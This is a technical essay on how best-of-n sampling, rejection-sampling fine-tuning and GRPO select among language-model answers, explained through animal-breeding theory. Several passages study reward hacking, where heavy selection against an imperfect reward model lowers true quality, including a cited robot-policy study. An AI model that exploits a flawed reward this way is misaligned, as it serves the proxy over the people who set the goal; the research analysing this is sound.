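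Expected true reward can change direction more than once as n increases, although the same paper claims that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward. If the claim held, the best n would be easy to find from a calibration sample with true scores. But if true reward is 1 for the half of answers with the lowest proxy scores, 2 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9% and 3 for the top 1%, then expected true reward is 1.33 for one sample, 1.43 for n = 2, 0.79 for n = 20 and 1.90 for n = 100, so it changes direction twice. It is guaranteed to change direction at most once if true reward itself does so at most once as the proxy percentile rises. This assumption is plausible for many reward models, but best-of-n sampling does not ensure that it holds.

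How much selection a reward model can usefully guide also depends on how much data it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its pairwise comparisons. They ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy's selected answers reached at any n. This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

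Their theory explains the slow growth with the same mathematics as the intensity table. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others, so even an ideal method can at most pick the best of about 2M normal draws. The expected value of that best draw grows as √(2 ln 2M). In this idealised model, doubling the achievable gain therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

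The evidence for this exact form is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers added noise to the preferences, ln M fitted that proxy slightly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting. The judge in these experiments was again a reward model, so the results don't measure the separate errors that human raters make.

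### Whether another rule would do better

When the scoring is perfect, best-of-n gives nearly the best possible result for a given KL divergence. Recent theory papers reach two different conclusions about best-of-n with imperfect scoring because they use different measures of success.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses how far the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of some better policy. The analysis uses ε for the reward model's root-mean-square error over the original policy's answers. One part of the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. Another part can grow as ε√n, because best-of-n can make a rare, wrongly scored answer up to n times as frequent. At the best n, the shortfall is of order ε^(2/3) in the worst case, whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε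 is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Best-of-n matches the optimal rate if the better policy never raises any answer's frequency by more than a moderate factor. Pass-or-fail rewards usually satisfy this condition, because the ideal policy drops the wrong answers and makes each correct one 1/p times as frequent, where p is the prompt's pass rate. The condition fails when p is very low.

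Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that a reward model learns from comparisons between answers, so the numerical size of the "true reward" may not mean much. They measure the win rate instead, and define the reward model's error as how often it misorders a pair of typical answers. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method up to a logarithmic factor. The worst cases for expected reward involve rare answers with very large rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. Their argument is persuasive for chat and creative writing, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but not by how much. It is less persuasive where a rare answer could do serious damage, because a win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as any other lost comparison.

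Both papers find that a large enough n does harm. Sriraman and Block propose a remedy that resembles how cattle farmers select breeding stock. The program samples N answers, keeps the top 1/M, and returns one of these at random. M sets the strength of selection, and a larger N only makes the cut-off more accurate. With M = 4 and normal scores, the selection intensity approaches 1.27 as N grows. Sriraman and Block prove that the method's guarantee does not get worse with more samples. But a developer still has to choose M, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where steady behaviour at large N is not essential.

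Another approach is to correct the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike the training data, so the method subtracts a penalty from the answer's score before choosing the best one. In the paper's experiments, performance with this penalty kept improving as n grew, while performance with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

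Soft best-of-n may help less than the artificial experiment suggests. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, using 75 candidates and four levels of softness. No single level gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper describes the improvement as modest.

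## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration: repeated truncation selection

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds inheritance to the selection in best-of-n sampling. A program samples several answers to each prompt, discards the bad ones and trains the model on the rest, so the next answers come from a changed distribution. Repeating these steps gives truncation selection as breeders practise it, in which each answer either becomes a parent, by being used for training, or contributes nothing to the next generation.

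### The algorithm and its variants

In each round, the program samples G rollouts for each prompt in a batch, scores them, and keeps those that pass or clear a cut-off. The optimiser then fits the policy to the kept rollouts by maximum likelihood, raising their log-probability as in ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples. A prompt with no passing rollout contributes nothing to the round. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no method of this kind can make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer to begin with.

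The idea goes back to expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017. In their method, a slow tree search finds good moves in a game and a fast network learns to imitate them, which improves the next search. Language-model versions replace the search with sampling and filtering. They include STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), RAFT, or reward-ranked fine-tuning (Dong and colleagues, 2023), and ReST, or reinforced self-training (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023). *BRiTE* (2025) connects this family to expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variable is the reasoning. Filtering collects samples of reasoning that led to a correct answer, and fine-tuning makes such reasoning more likely.

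The variants differ in how they choose parents. With a fixed reward cut-off, the fraction of rollouts kept grows as the model improves. Keeping the top k rollouts in each group instead holds that fraction constant and lets the cut-off rise, but even a uniformly bad group supplies k parents. RAFT keeps the rollouts with the highest reward in each group. When the reward is pass-or-fail, these are usually all the rollouts that passed.

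The training recipe for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, selects on two traits, the final answer and the reasoning. It draws four rollouts per query and keeps those whose final answer reaches a task-specific score. Another language model then rejects rollouts whose reasoning is incoherent, repetitive or takes shortcuts, which makes lucky guesses less likely to become parents.

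They also differ in which model they train. RAFT continues from the current model, whereas the Hy-Embodied recipe uses the selected answers to retrain an earlier saved copy. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, note that STaR also restarts from the original model in each round, and that it takes only one answer per prompt, choosing the most probable token at each position. One answer gives no variation within a prompt, so STaR selects among prompts and learns from those the model already gets right. For difficult problems, it can supply the correct answer and ask the model for reasoning that leads to it. This introduces answers the model rarely produces unaided, much as a breeder brings outside stock into a herd.

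### Selection is strongest on hard prompts

With a pass-or-fail reward, the selected fraction is the prompt's pass rate p, so the developer does not choose how strict the selection is. All the selected answers pass, so the selection differential is 1 − p and the selection intensity is √((1 − p)/p), which is also the upper limit for best-of-n. If the new policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected answers, each correct answer becomes 1/p times as frequent.

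| Pass rate | Selection intensity | Growth of each correct answer in an exact round | Chance that 4 rollouts include a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 100-fold | 4% |
| 10% | 3.00 | 10-fold | 34% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2-fold | 94% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 1.1-fold | 99.99% |

Selection is therefore strongest on the prompts that least often yield a surviving answer. How much this selection affects the model also depends on whether the program trains on one surviving answer per prompt or on all of them.

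Pooling all the survivors into one training set, as RAFT does, gives a prompt with a 90% pass rate nine times as many examples as one with a 10% pass rate. A single small gradient step on this set has the same average effect as a plain policy gradient step with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the extra pressure on hard prompts disappears.

If the program keeps one random survivor per prompt, or averages over each prompt's survivors, the update weights each prompt by an additional factor of (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p. With four rollouts, this factor is 3.4 at a pass rate of 10% and 1.1 at 90%. Davis and Recht show that the averaged version approximately maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. Two programs that are both described as rejection-sampling fine-tuning can therefore differ threefold in the weight they give a difficult prompt.

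### One prompt through one round

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly 10% of the time, giving a common type of correct answer with frequency 0.08 and a rare type with frequency 0.02. In an exact round, the program draws an unlimited sample and the new policy matches the distribution of surviving answers. The pass rate rises from 10% to 100%, and the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Further rounds leave the policy unchanged because every answer now gets the same reward.

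In practice, developers stop training well short of a perfect fit to the passing answers. At a 10% pass rate, a group of 16 rollouts would contain 1.6 passes on average and none 19% of the time, so a perfect fit would mean memorising one or two answers.

One way to model a partial round is to move the policy a fifth of the way from the old distribution to the survivors'. This would happen if the network exactly fitted a training set of 80% unfiltered rollouts and 20% survivors. In the breeder's equation, this is a heritability of 0.2, so the response is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Another way is to take one gradient step on the survivors, with a separate logit for each answer type. The last column below uses a step size of 0.82, which gives the same pass rate.

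| | Start | Exact round | Partial round, by mixing | Partial round, by gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 0.900 | 0 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Common correct type | 0.080 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.241 |
| Rare correct type | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.039 |
| Pass rate | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| Common to rare correct | 4.0 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |

Under mixing, the next two rounds raise the pass rate to 42% and 54%. The gains get smaller because the selection differential shrinks. If the unfiltered 80% always came from the original model instead of the current one, the pass rate would reach 28% in the first round and stay there. The same would happen if the developer restarted from the original model each round and the fit always covered a fifth of the distance. On this account, repeating a restart method helps mainly because a better model produces survivors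 for prompts that previously had none.

The gradient step favours the common correct type, for the reason given in the comparison with the replicator equation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a stronger effect for STaR, a "winner-takes-all" collapse onto one correct answer. In their equation, the logarithm of the ratio of two correct answers' frequencies grows at a rate equal to the difference between those frequencies, divided by p.

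In the softmax model used here, that rate has an additional factor of 1 − p. The factor matters late in training, when almost every answer passes and the filter removes almost nothing, because training a model on its own unfiltered samples has no effect on average. The common type's lead over the rare one still grows, but more and more slowly, whereas without the factor it would grow exponentially. The slower growth seems the better prediction for methods that sample their answers at random. STaR trains only on the most probable answer, which could still leave just one type.

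### The limit of repeated curation

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the limit of repeated selection and exact refitting. In its main example, an image generator offers each user K pictures, and the next generator is trained on the pictures users pick. The probability that a user picks a given picture is proportional to exp(r), where r is the picture's reward. This rule is softer than truncation because users sometimes pick a lower-reward picture.

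They prove that each round raises the mean of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward the starting model can reach. As in Fisher's theorem, improvement depends on variance. The formula gives a minimum, and the actual gain can be much larger. With rewards of 1 and 0, K = 4 and a pass rate of 10%, it guarantees a rise to 14.3%, while working out the four-way choice directly gives 17.7%. No output can become more than K times as frequent in one round, so a small K restrains selection.

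Over many rounds, the mean reward approaches the maximum and the variance of reward vanishes. If the starting model gives the top-reward outputs some probability, the distribution converges to the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Ferbach and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity, which is accurate for outputs below the top reward, but the outputs that share the top reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the theory therefore predicts no loss of variety among correct answers. This prediction assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, and the gradient-step column above shows how the result changes without the perfect fit.

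Slight differences in reward are enough to change the outcome. Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. The proportions of the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A reward model with a slight preference between two equally good styles of answer could similarly make the preferred style increasingly common.

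Mixing in reference data restrains this process, as steady immigration does in a biological population. When two-thirds of the pictures were real and one-third were curated, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The paper proves that the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays bounded through all rounds if the curated share is below 1/K. With K = 4 and a curated share of one-fifth, the bound is 1.39 nats. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data does not protect a model against curators who deliberately pick the wrong samples.

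### Rejection sampling against policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods can also learn from failed answers, so discarding them seems wasteful. To measure how much accuracy this loses, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct with both RAFT and GRPO on about 860,000 mathematics problems. Both methods used 1,024 prompts per iteration and four rollouts per prompt. The researchers measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 answers to each problem.

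They also built RAFT++, which corrects for some updates using rollouts from a slightly older policy. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and clips that weight to limit the size of an update. In the table below, Reinforce is the basic policy gradient with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen (%) | Average accuracy, LLaMA (%) |
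|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on only the successful answers achieves most of the improvement over the starting model. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.8 points between RAFT++ and GRPO have no error bars, so they are weak evidence that GRPO is better. Clipping mattered more than expected. RAFT with the correction but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

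The training curves are more informative than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy also dropped much faster. Its progress slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, once entropy was low, and it then fell behind GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a policy trained only on its successes stops producing varied reasoning, which leaves less variation to select from.

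They tested this by raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets the optimiser raise a token's probability further in one update. On LLaMA, this kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training. The result supports their explanation, but a looser limit changes the size of the updates as well as their effect on variety, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

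### Robertson's theory of selection limits

Animal breeders are familiar with fast early progress followed by a plateau. In *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, Robertson (1960) studied how far selection can take a population before its variation runs out, and showed that, because of drift, a gene variant's chance of fixation depends on its starting frequency and on N × s, where N is the effective number of parents and s is the variant's selective advantage. Under truncation selection, s is the selection intensity times the variant's effect on the trait, measured in standard deviations. For a given population, the limit therefore depends on N times the selection intensity, and keeping fewer parents raises the intensity but lowers N.

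Suppose a breeder measures T animals in each generation and keeps the best share w. There are wT parents. For a normally distributed trait, the selection intensity is z/w, where z is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. Multiplying the two gives

N × intensity = wT × z/w = Tz

The share w cancels, leaving only the height of the curve, which is greatest at the mean. The limit is therefore furthest away when the breeder keeps half the animals, a result Robertson credits to Dempster.

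He also calculated the total gain when N times the intensity is small. Drift then removes about 1/(2N) of the genetic variance in each generation, so the gains shrink geometrically and add up to 2N times the first generation's gain. With 100 animals measured, keeping the best 10 gives a selection intensity of 1.75 and a total gain of 20 times the first generation's. Keeping the best 50 gives an intensity of only 0.80, but a total gain of 100 times its first generation's. The first generation therefore gains less than half as much as when 10 are kept, but the total gain is 2.3 times as large.

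By the same series, however, the lenient programme overtakes the strict one only in the 53rd generation. Robertson estimated that a programme needs up to about 1.4N generations to achieve half its total gain, which is 14 generations with 10 parents and 70 with 50. He also found that the limit changes little when the kept share is near its best value, especially in large populations, so a breeder who keeps somewhat less than half loses little long-term gain.

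The theory's predictions have been fairly accurate. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?*, a 2013 conference paper, compares them with selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, in which the gains over 50 generations were about 10–20% lower than predicted.

A limited budget or a deadline favours stricter selection. When the same paper fixes the total number of individuals a programme can evaluate, the best share to keep is 27% if the population size stays constant, or 39% if it shrinks on an optimal schedule. With a constant population and a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the best plan is about 121 individuals per generation for 82 generations, with 33 kept each time. In a simulation of 20 years of plant breeding, *Optimal cross selection for long-term genetic gain in two-part programs* found that gain rose steeply with effective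 population size up to about 10 and then declined.

### Whether "keep half" applies to rollouts

A version of Robertson's result holds even when a verifier gives only pass-or-fail scores, which don't form a bell curve. At a pass rate of p, a group of G rollouts has about pG parents and the selection intensity is √((1 − p)/p), so their product is G√(p(1 − p)). This is greatest at a pass rate of 50%. Developers cannot set the pass rate directly, so they can use this result to choose which prompts to train on, rather than how many answers to keep.

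Training on a random subset of the correct rollouts, such as one of eight passes in a group, reduces the number of parents without changing the selection intensity. In Robertson's terms, this is a loss with no compensating gain, though a developer may still accept it to stop easy prompts from dominating the training set. The kept fraction is a real choice only when rewards are graded, because a higher cut-off then selects better answers as well as fewer.

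Even with graded rewards, some of Robertson's assumptions fit badly. Loss is permanent in his model, but the policy can usually still produce an answer type that is missing from one round's survivors. The risk of losing a correct type by chance therefore depends on the size of each update as well as the number of survivors.

Robertson also assumed that genes pass to offspring independently, so that selection can bring together good variants from different parents. He listed the omission of linkage, the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together, among the defects of his model, and expected linkage to move the best share to keep somewhat below one half. Linkage is severe in rejection sampling because a useful step and an irrelevant habit in the same rollout get equal credit. The network may be able to combine the opening of one surviving rollout with the ending of another, but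 Robertson's theory does not predict how well.

The most practical objection is that fine-tuning may involve too few generations. The Hy-Embodied recipe places a single round of rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. With so few rounds, Robertson's equations predict a larger gain from strict selection, because lenient selection has no time to catch up. RAFT runs for hundreds of iterations, but each one moves the policy only slightly, so an iteration may count for much less than a full generation.

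The plateau that Xiong and colleagues observed resembles Robertson's trade-off, but their experiment did not test that trade-off. RAFT++ and GRPO drew the same number of rollouts and differed in whether they used the failures, not in how strictly they selected among the successes. A direct test would use a graded reward and a fixed number of rollouts, vary the selection cut-off, and continue training until every version stopped improving.

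## Group-relative policy optimisation: selection among answers to the same prompt

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares a model's sampled answers to the same prompt, then trains the model to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely adopted for training reasoning models. Several variants scale the comparison differently, and the scaling determines how strongly selection acts on easy and hard prompts.

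### The algorithm

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek. PPO, the method they started from, gets its baseline from a value network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward. GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the group's average reward as the baseline. One training step runs as follows:

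1. The program samples G rollouts for each prompt in a batch and scores them, as in the general training loop.
2. Within each group, the program subtracts the group's mean reward from every reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is the rollout's advantage, and all its tokens share it.
3. The optimiser updates the policy with these advantages, within limits set by clipping.

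Clipping matters when the program makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. The program divides each token's current probability by its probability when sampled. A token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and this ratio rises above 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 0.8. In their main experiment, Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect.

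Clipping restrains rare tokens much more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. If the ratio of new to old probability is capped at 1.2, the limit is 0.012 for the rare token and 1.08 for the common one, which no probability can reach. The paper therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8.

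The original method also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. It used about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled answers to each, and raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

### Selection within families

Breeders would call selection among answers to the same prompt within-family selection. A pig breeder who keeps the heaviest piglets on the farm will mostly choose from litters whose mothers had plenty of milk, and a mother's milk supply is a poor guide to her piglets' own genes. Keeping the heaviest piglet in each litter avoids the problem, because littermates share a mother. In fine-tuning, the difficulty of a prompt affects an answer's reward as milk supply affects a piglet's weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the group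 mean as a prompt-local baseline, meaning that a rollout earns a positive advantage only if its reward is above the average for rollouts from the same prompt.

Within-family selection has a drawback for breeders because it ignores genetic differences between litters. Fine-tuning doesn't have this drawback because answers to different prompts never compete for the same probability, so ranking a proof against a piece of code would have no benefit.

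GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong rollouts, whereas truncation selection only leaves them out of training. This changes the average update less than one might expect. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct. Rejection sampling that averages over a prompt's surviving rollouts gives each correct rollout a weight of 2 and each wrong one 0, while GRPO gives them 1 and −1. Every weight is 1 higher under rejection sampling, so for this group it is equivalent to GRPO plus unfiltered training on all eight rollouts.

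Training on unfiltered samples has no effect on average, but any single step reinforces whichever answers the program happened to draw, so it adds drift without selection. This is clearest when every rollout in a group is correct, because rejection sampling still reinforces all of them while GRPO makes no change. Drift reduces variety over time, which may partly explain why Xiong and colleagues saw entropy fall faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO.

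### A group of eight

With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages depend only on the group size G and the number of correct rollouts k. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. A correct rollout is 1 − k/G above the mean, and a wrong one is k/G below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

advantage of a correct rollout = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a wrong rollout = −√(k/(G − k))

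| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Sum of the positive advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

When only one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets seven times the weight that each success gets in a group with only one failure. A lone failure is pushed down as strongly as a lone success is pushed up. The group as a whole has the most influence when half its rollouts are correct, although no single rollout then has more weight than the others.

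The advantage of a correct rollout equals the selection intensity of keeping only the correct rollouts, √((1 − p)/p), with p replaced by the observed share k/G. The advantage of a wrong rollout is minus the selection intensity of keeping only the wrong rollouts.

### Groups without variation

If all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The program has paid for G rollouts and learned nothing from them. For a prompt with pass rate p, the probability of such a zero-variance group is

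p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often different prompts avoided this problem in training with groups of eight answers. The hardest prompts, labelled "unlearnable", contributed to an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. A model may therefore have had few chances to learn from some of the prompts it seems unable to learn. The researchers did not store the answers, so they could not rule out that the model also lacked the necessary knowledge.

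When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and selection has no effect, but only the all-wrong group is a missed opportunity. In *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) propose giving partial credit for wrong answers. A second language model compares each answer with a reference solution to find the first mistake. The longer the correct part before the mistake, the higher the reward, up to a limit below the reward for a correct answer. Rewards then usually vary within an all-wrong group, so selection can act on it.

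However, partial credit can give a slightly better wrong answer the same advantage as a lone correct one. If seven wrong answers get equal rewards and an eighth gets slightly more, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65. Chen and colleagues found better average performance with partial credit across models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, particularly in early and middle training, when all-wrong groups are common. Not every one of their nine benchmarks showed an improvement.

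*DAPO* replaces the uninformative groups using a method it calls dynamic sampling. The program discards every group in which the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Each batch had 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

Dynamic sampling replaces uninformative groups with groups from new prompts, which increases the number of informative groups in each update. In ordinary GRPO, this number falls as the model learns to solve more prompts on every attempt, and the average update becomes smaller and noisier. Dynamic sampling does not change the relative influence of the prompts, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. It also does not add rollouts for the old prompts, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1% is no more likely to produce a usable group than before.

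The *DAPO* experiments tested a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 30% with ordinary GRPO. Four changes, including the higher clipping limit, raised the score to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. DeepSeek had earlier reached 47% with the same starting model, after twice as many training steps.

The jump from 42% to 50% is the largest in the series, but it is an imperfect measure of dynamic sampling's effect. The researchers added the changes one at a time in a fixed order, so the gain might have been different without the other four. Counting training steps also makes the method look more efficient than it is, because each step needs more rollouts. At a pass rate of 5%, the program has to sample 1.8 groups of 16 on average to get one mixed group, and at 1% it needs 6.7. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric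 Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns of this extra computation, but the *DAPO* paper argues that a few very long answers usually determine how long sampling takes, so extra rollouts need not add much waiting time.

### What each normalisation optimises

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but a program could also divide by the group's mean reward or the variance, or skip the division. Davis and Recht show that with pass-or-fail rewards, each choice amounts to maximising a different increasing function of the pass rate, averaged over prompts.

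The gradient of a function h(p) is its slope h′(p) times the gradient of p. The plain policy gradient, also known as REINFORCE, follows the gradient of p. Dividing a prompt's advantages by a quantity D that depends only on p multiplies that gradient by 1/D, so training maximises the function whose slope is 1/D. For GRPO, D is √(p(1 − p)), and that function is 2 arcsin √p.

The table assumes enough rollouts to measure the mean and standard deviation exactly. The last column gives the selection intensity that the replicator equation would produce, as a multiple of the step size η.

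| Divide by | Function maximised | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 | Selection intensity ÷ η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain policy gradient) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | √(p(1 − p)) |
| Mean (rejection sampling, averaged over each prompt's survivors) | ln p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 | √((1 − p)/p) |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 | 1 |
| Variance | ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds | 101 | 4 | 101 | 1/√(p(1 − p)) |

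The slope is the weight that training gives to a small increase in the pass rate. GRPO gives an increase from 1% to 2% about the same weight as one from 98% to 99%, and several times the weight of one from 50% to 51%. Rejection sampling also gives extra weight to gains on hard prompts, but not to gains on easy ones.

The intensity column follows from the Price equation. The pass rate changes by η times the covariance between advantage and reward, which is η times the variance of reward divided by D. Dividing this change by the standard deviation of reward gives the selection intensity. For GRPO, everything cancels except η, so the mean reward of every prompt moves by the same number of standard deviations per step. This is like a breeding programme that selects equally strictly within every family, whatever the family's average.

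Biologists also divide by the mean when they model selection. Each generation, a type's frequency is multiplied by its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. If fitness is a reward of 1 or 0, this update is exactly one round of rejection sampling.

The size of an update depends on the gradient of p as well as on the slope. This gradient is small for very hard and very easy prompts. In the simplest model, with a single logit for correct against wrong, it is p(1 − p). With a plain policy gradient, a prompt at 50% then gets about 25 times the update of a prompt at 1%. GRPO with exact averages reduces this ratio to about 5. The normalisation therefore raises the relative weight of very hard and very easy prompts, but medium prompts still get the largest updates.

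For a single prompt, all these functions have the same best answer and the same uphill direction, so the normalisation affects only the speed of training. It matters when many prompts share one network, whose limited capacity to change must be divided among them. Even then, a sufficiently flexible model could reach a pass rate of 100% on every prompt, which maximises all the functions. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain pass rate, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

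### How the number of rollouts limits the slope

With eight rollouts, the lowest nonzero pass rate that can be observed is 12.5%, from one correct rollout, whether the true rate is 10% or one in a million. The steep slopes in the table therefore don't occur with small groups.

Davis and Recht do not work out the resulting limit, but it follows from their general formula. Consider one rollout, and let s be the number of correct rollouts among the other G − 1. Write b_s for the weight the rollout gets if it is correct and a_s for its weight if it is wrong. The actual slope is then the average of b_s − a_s over all the values that s might take:

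h′(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) × (probability of s correct among G − 1)

When p is very small, s is almost always zero, so the slope approaches b₀ − a₀. A wrong rollout in an all-wrong group has zero weight in both methods, so a₀ = 0. A lone correct rollout has a weight b₀ of G in rejection sampling and √(G − 1) in GRPO. No other value of s gives a larger difference in either method, so the slope for rare successes cannot exceed G for rejection sampling or √(G − 1) for GRPO.

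| Method | Slope at p = 0.01 with 8 rollouts | With 64 rollouts | With exact averages | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 7.7 | 47 | 100 | G |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.05 | √(G − 1) |
| Dividing by the variance | 7.8 | 48 | 101 | G |

Rejection sampling has a limit of G, just as best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as frequent. GRPO's limit rises much more slowly with G. Going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises it from 2.6 to 7.9, and raising it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rollouts. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) tried two group sizes, and the limit for the smaller one, 4, is only 1.7.

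As a result, GRPO with eight rollouts is much closer to the plain policy gradient than it would be with exact averages. Its slope is 2.6 at a pass rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%, a ratio of 1.4, whereas exact averages would give a ratio of 5. A prompt with a 50% pass rate still gets an update about 18 times as large as one with a 1% pass rate.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that once a program has dropped the groups with zero variance, the estimated advantages in the remaining groups are wrong on average. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct them. For example, in a group of eight with both correct and incorrect answers, a correct rollout's advantage must lie between 0.38 and 2.65, but the exact value would be 4.36 at a pass rate of 5% and 0.23 at 95%. In such mixed groups, GRPO therefore gives correct answers too little credit on the hard prompt and too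 much on the easy one.

### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake. Prompts with very high or very low pass rates have small standard deviations, so the division gives them extra weight, which the paper calls a "question-level difficulty bias". Its alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the group mean without dividing. In a group of eight with one success, the correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. With four successes, each correct rollout gets 0.5 instead of 1.

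The paper also objects to the division by rollout length in the original GRPO formula. This gives each token in a 2,000-token rollout a quarter of the weight of a token in a 500-token rollout. When both rollouts are wrong, each token of the longer one is penalised less, so selection against long mistakes is weaker. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. *DAPO* addresses the same problem by averaging over all the tokens in the group, but it keeps the division by the standard deviation.

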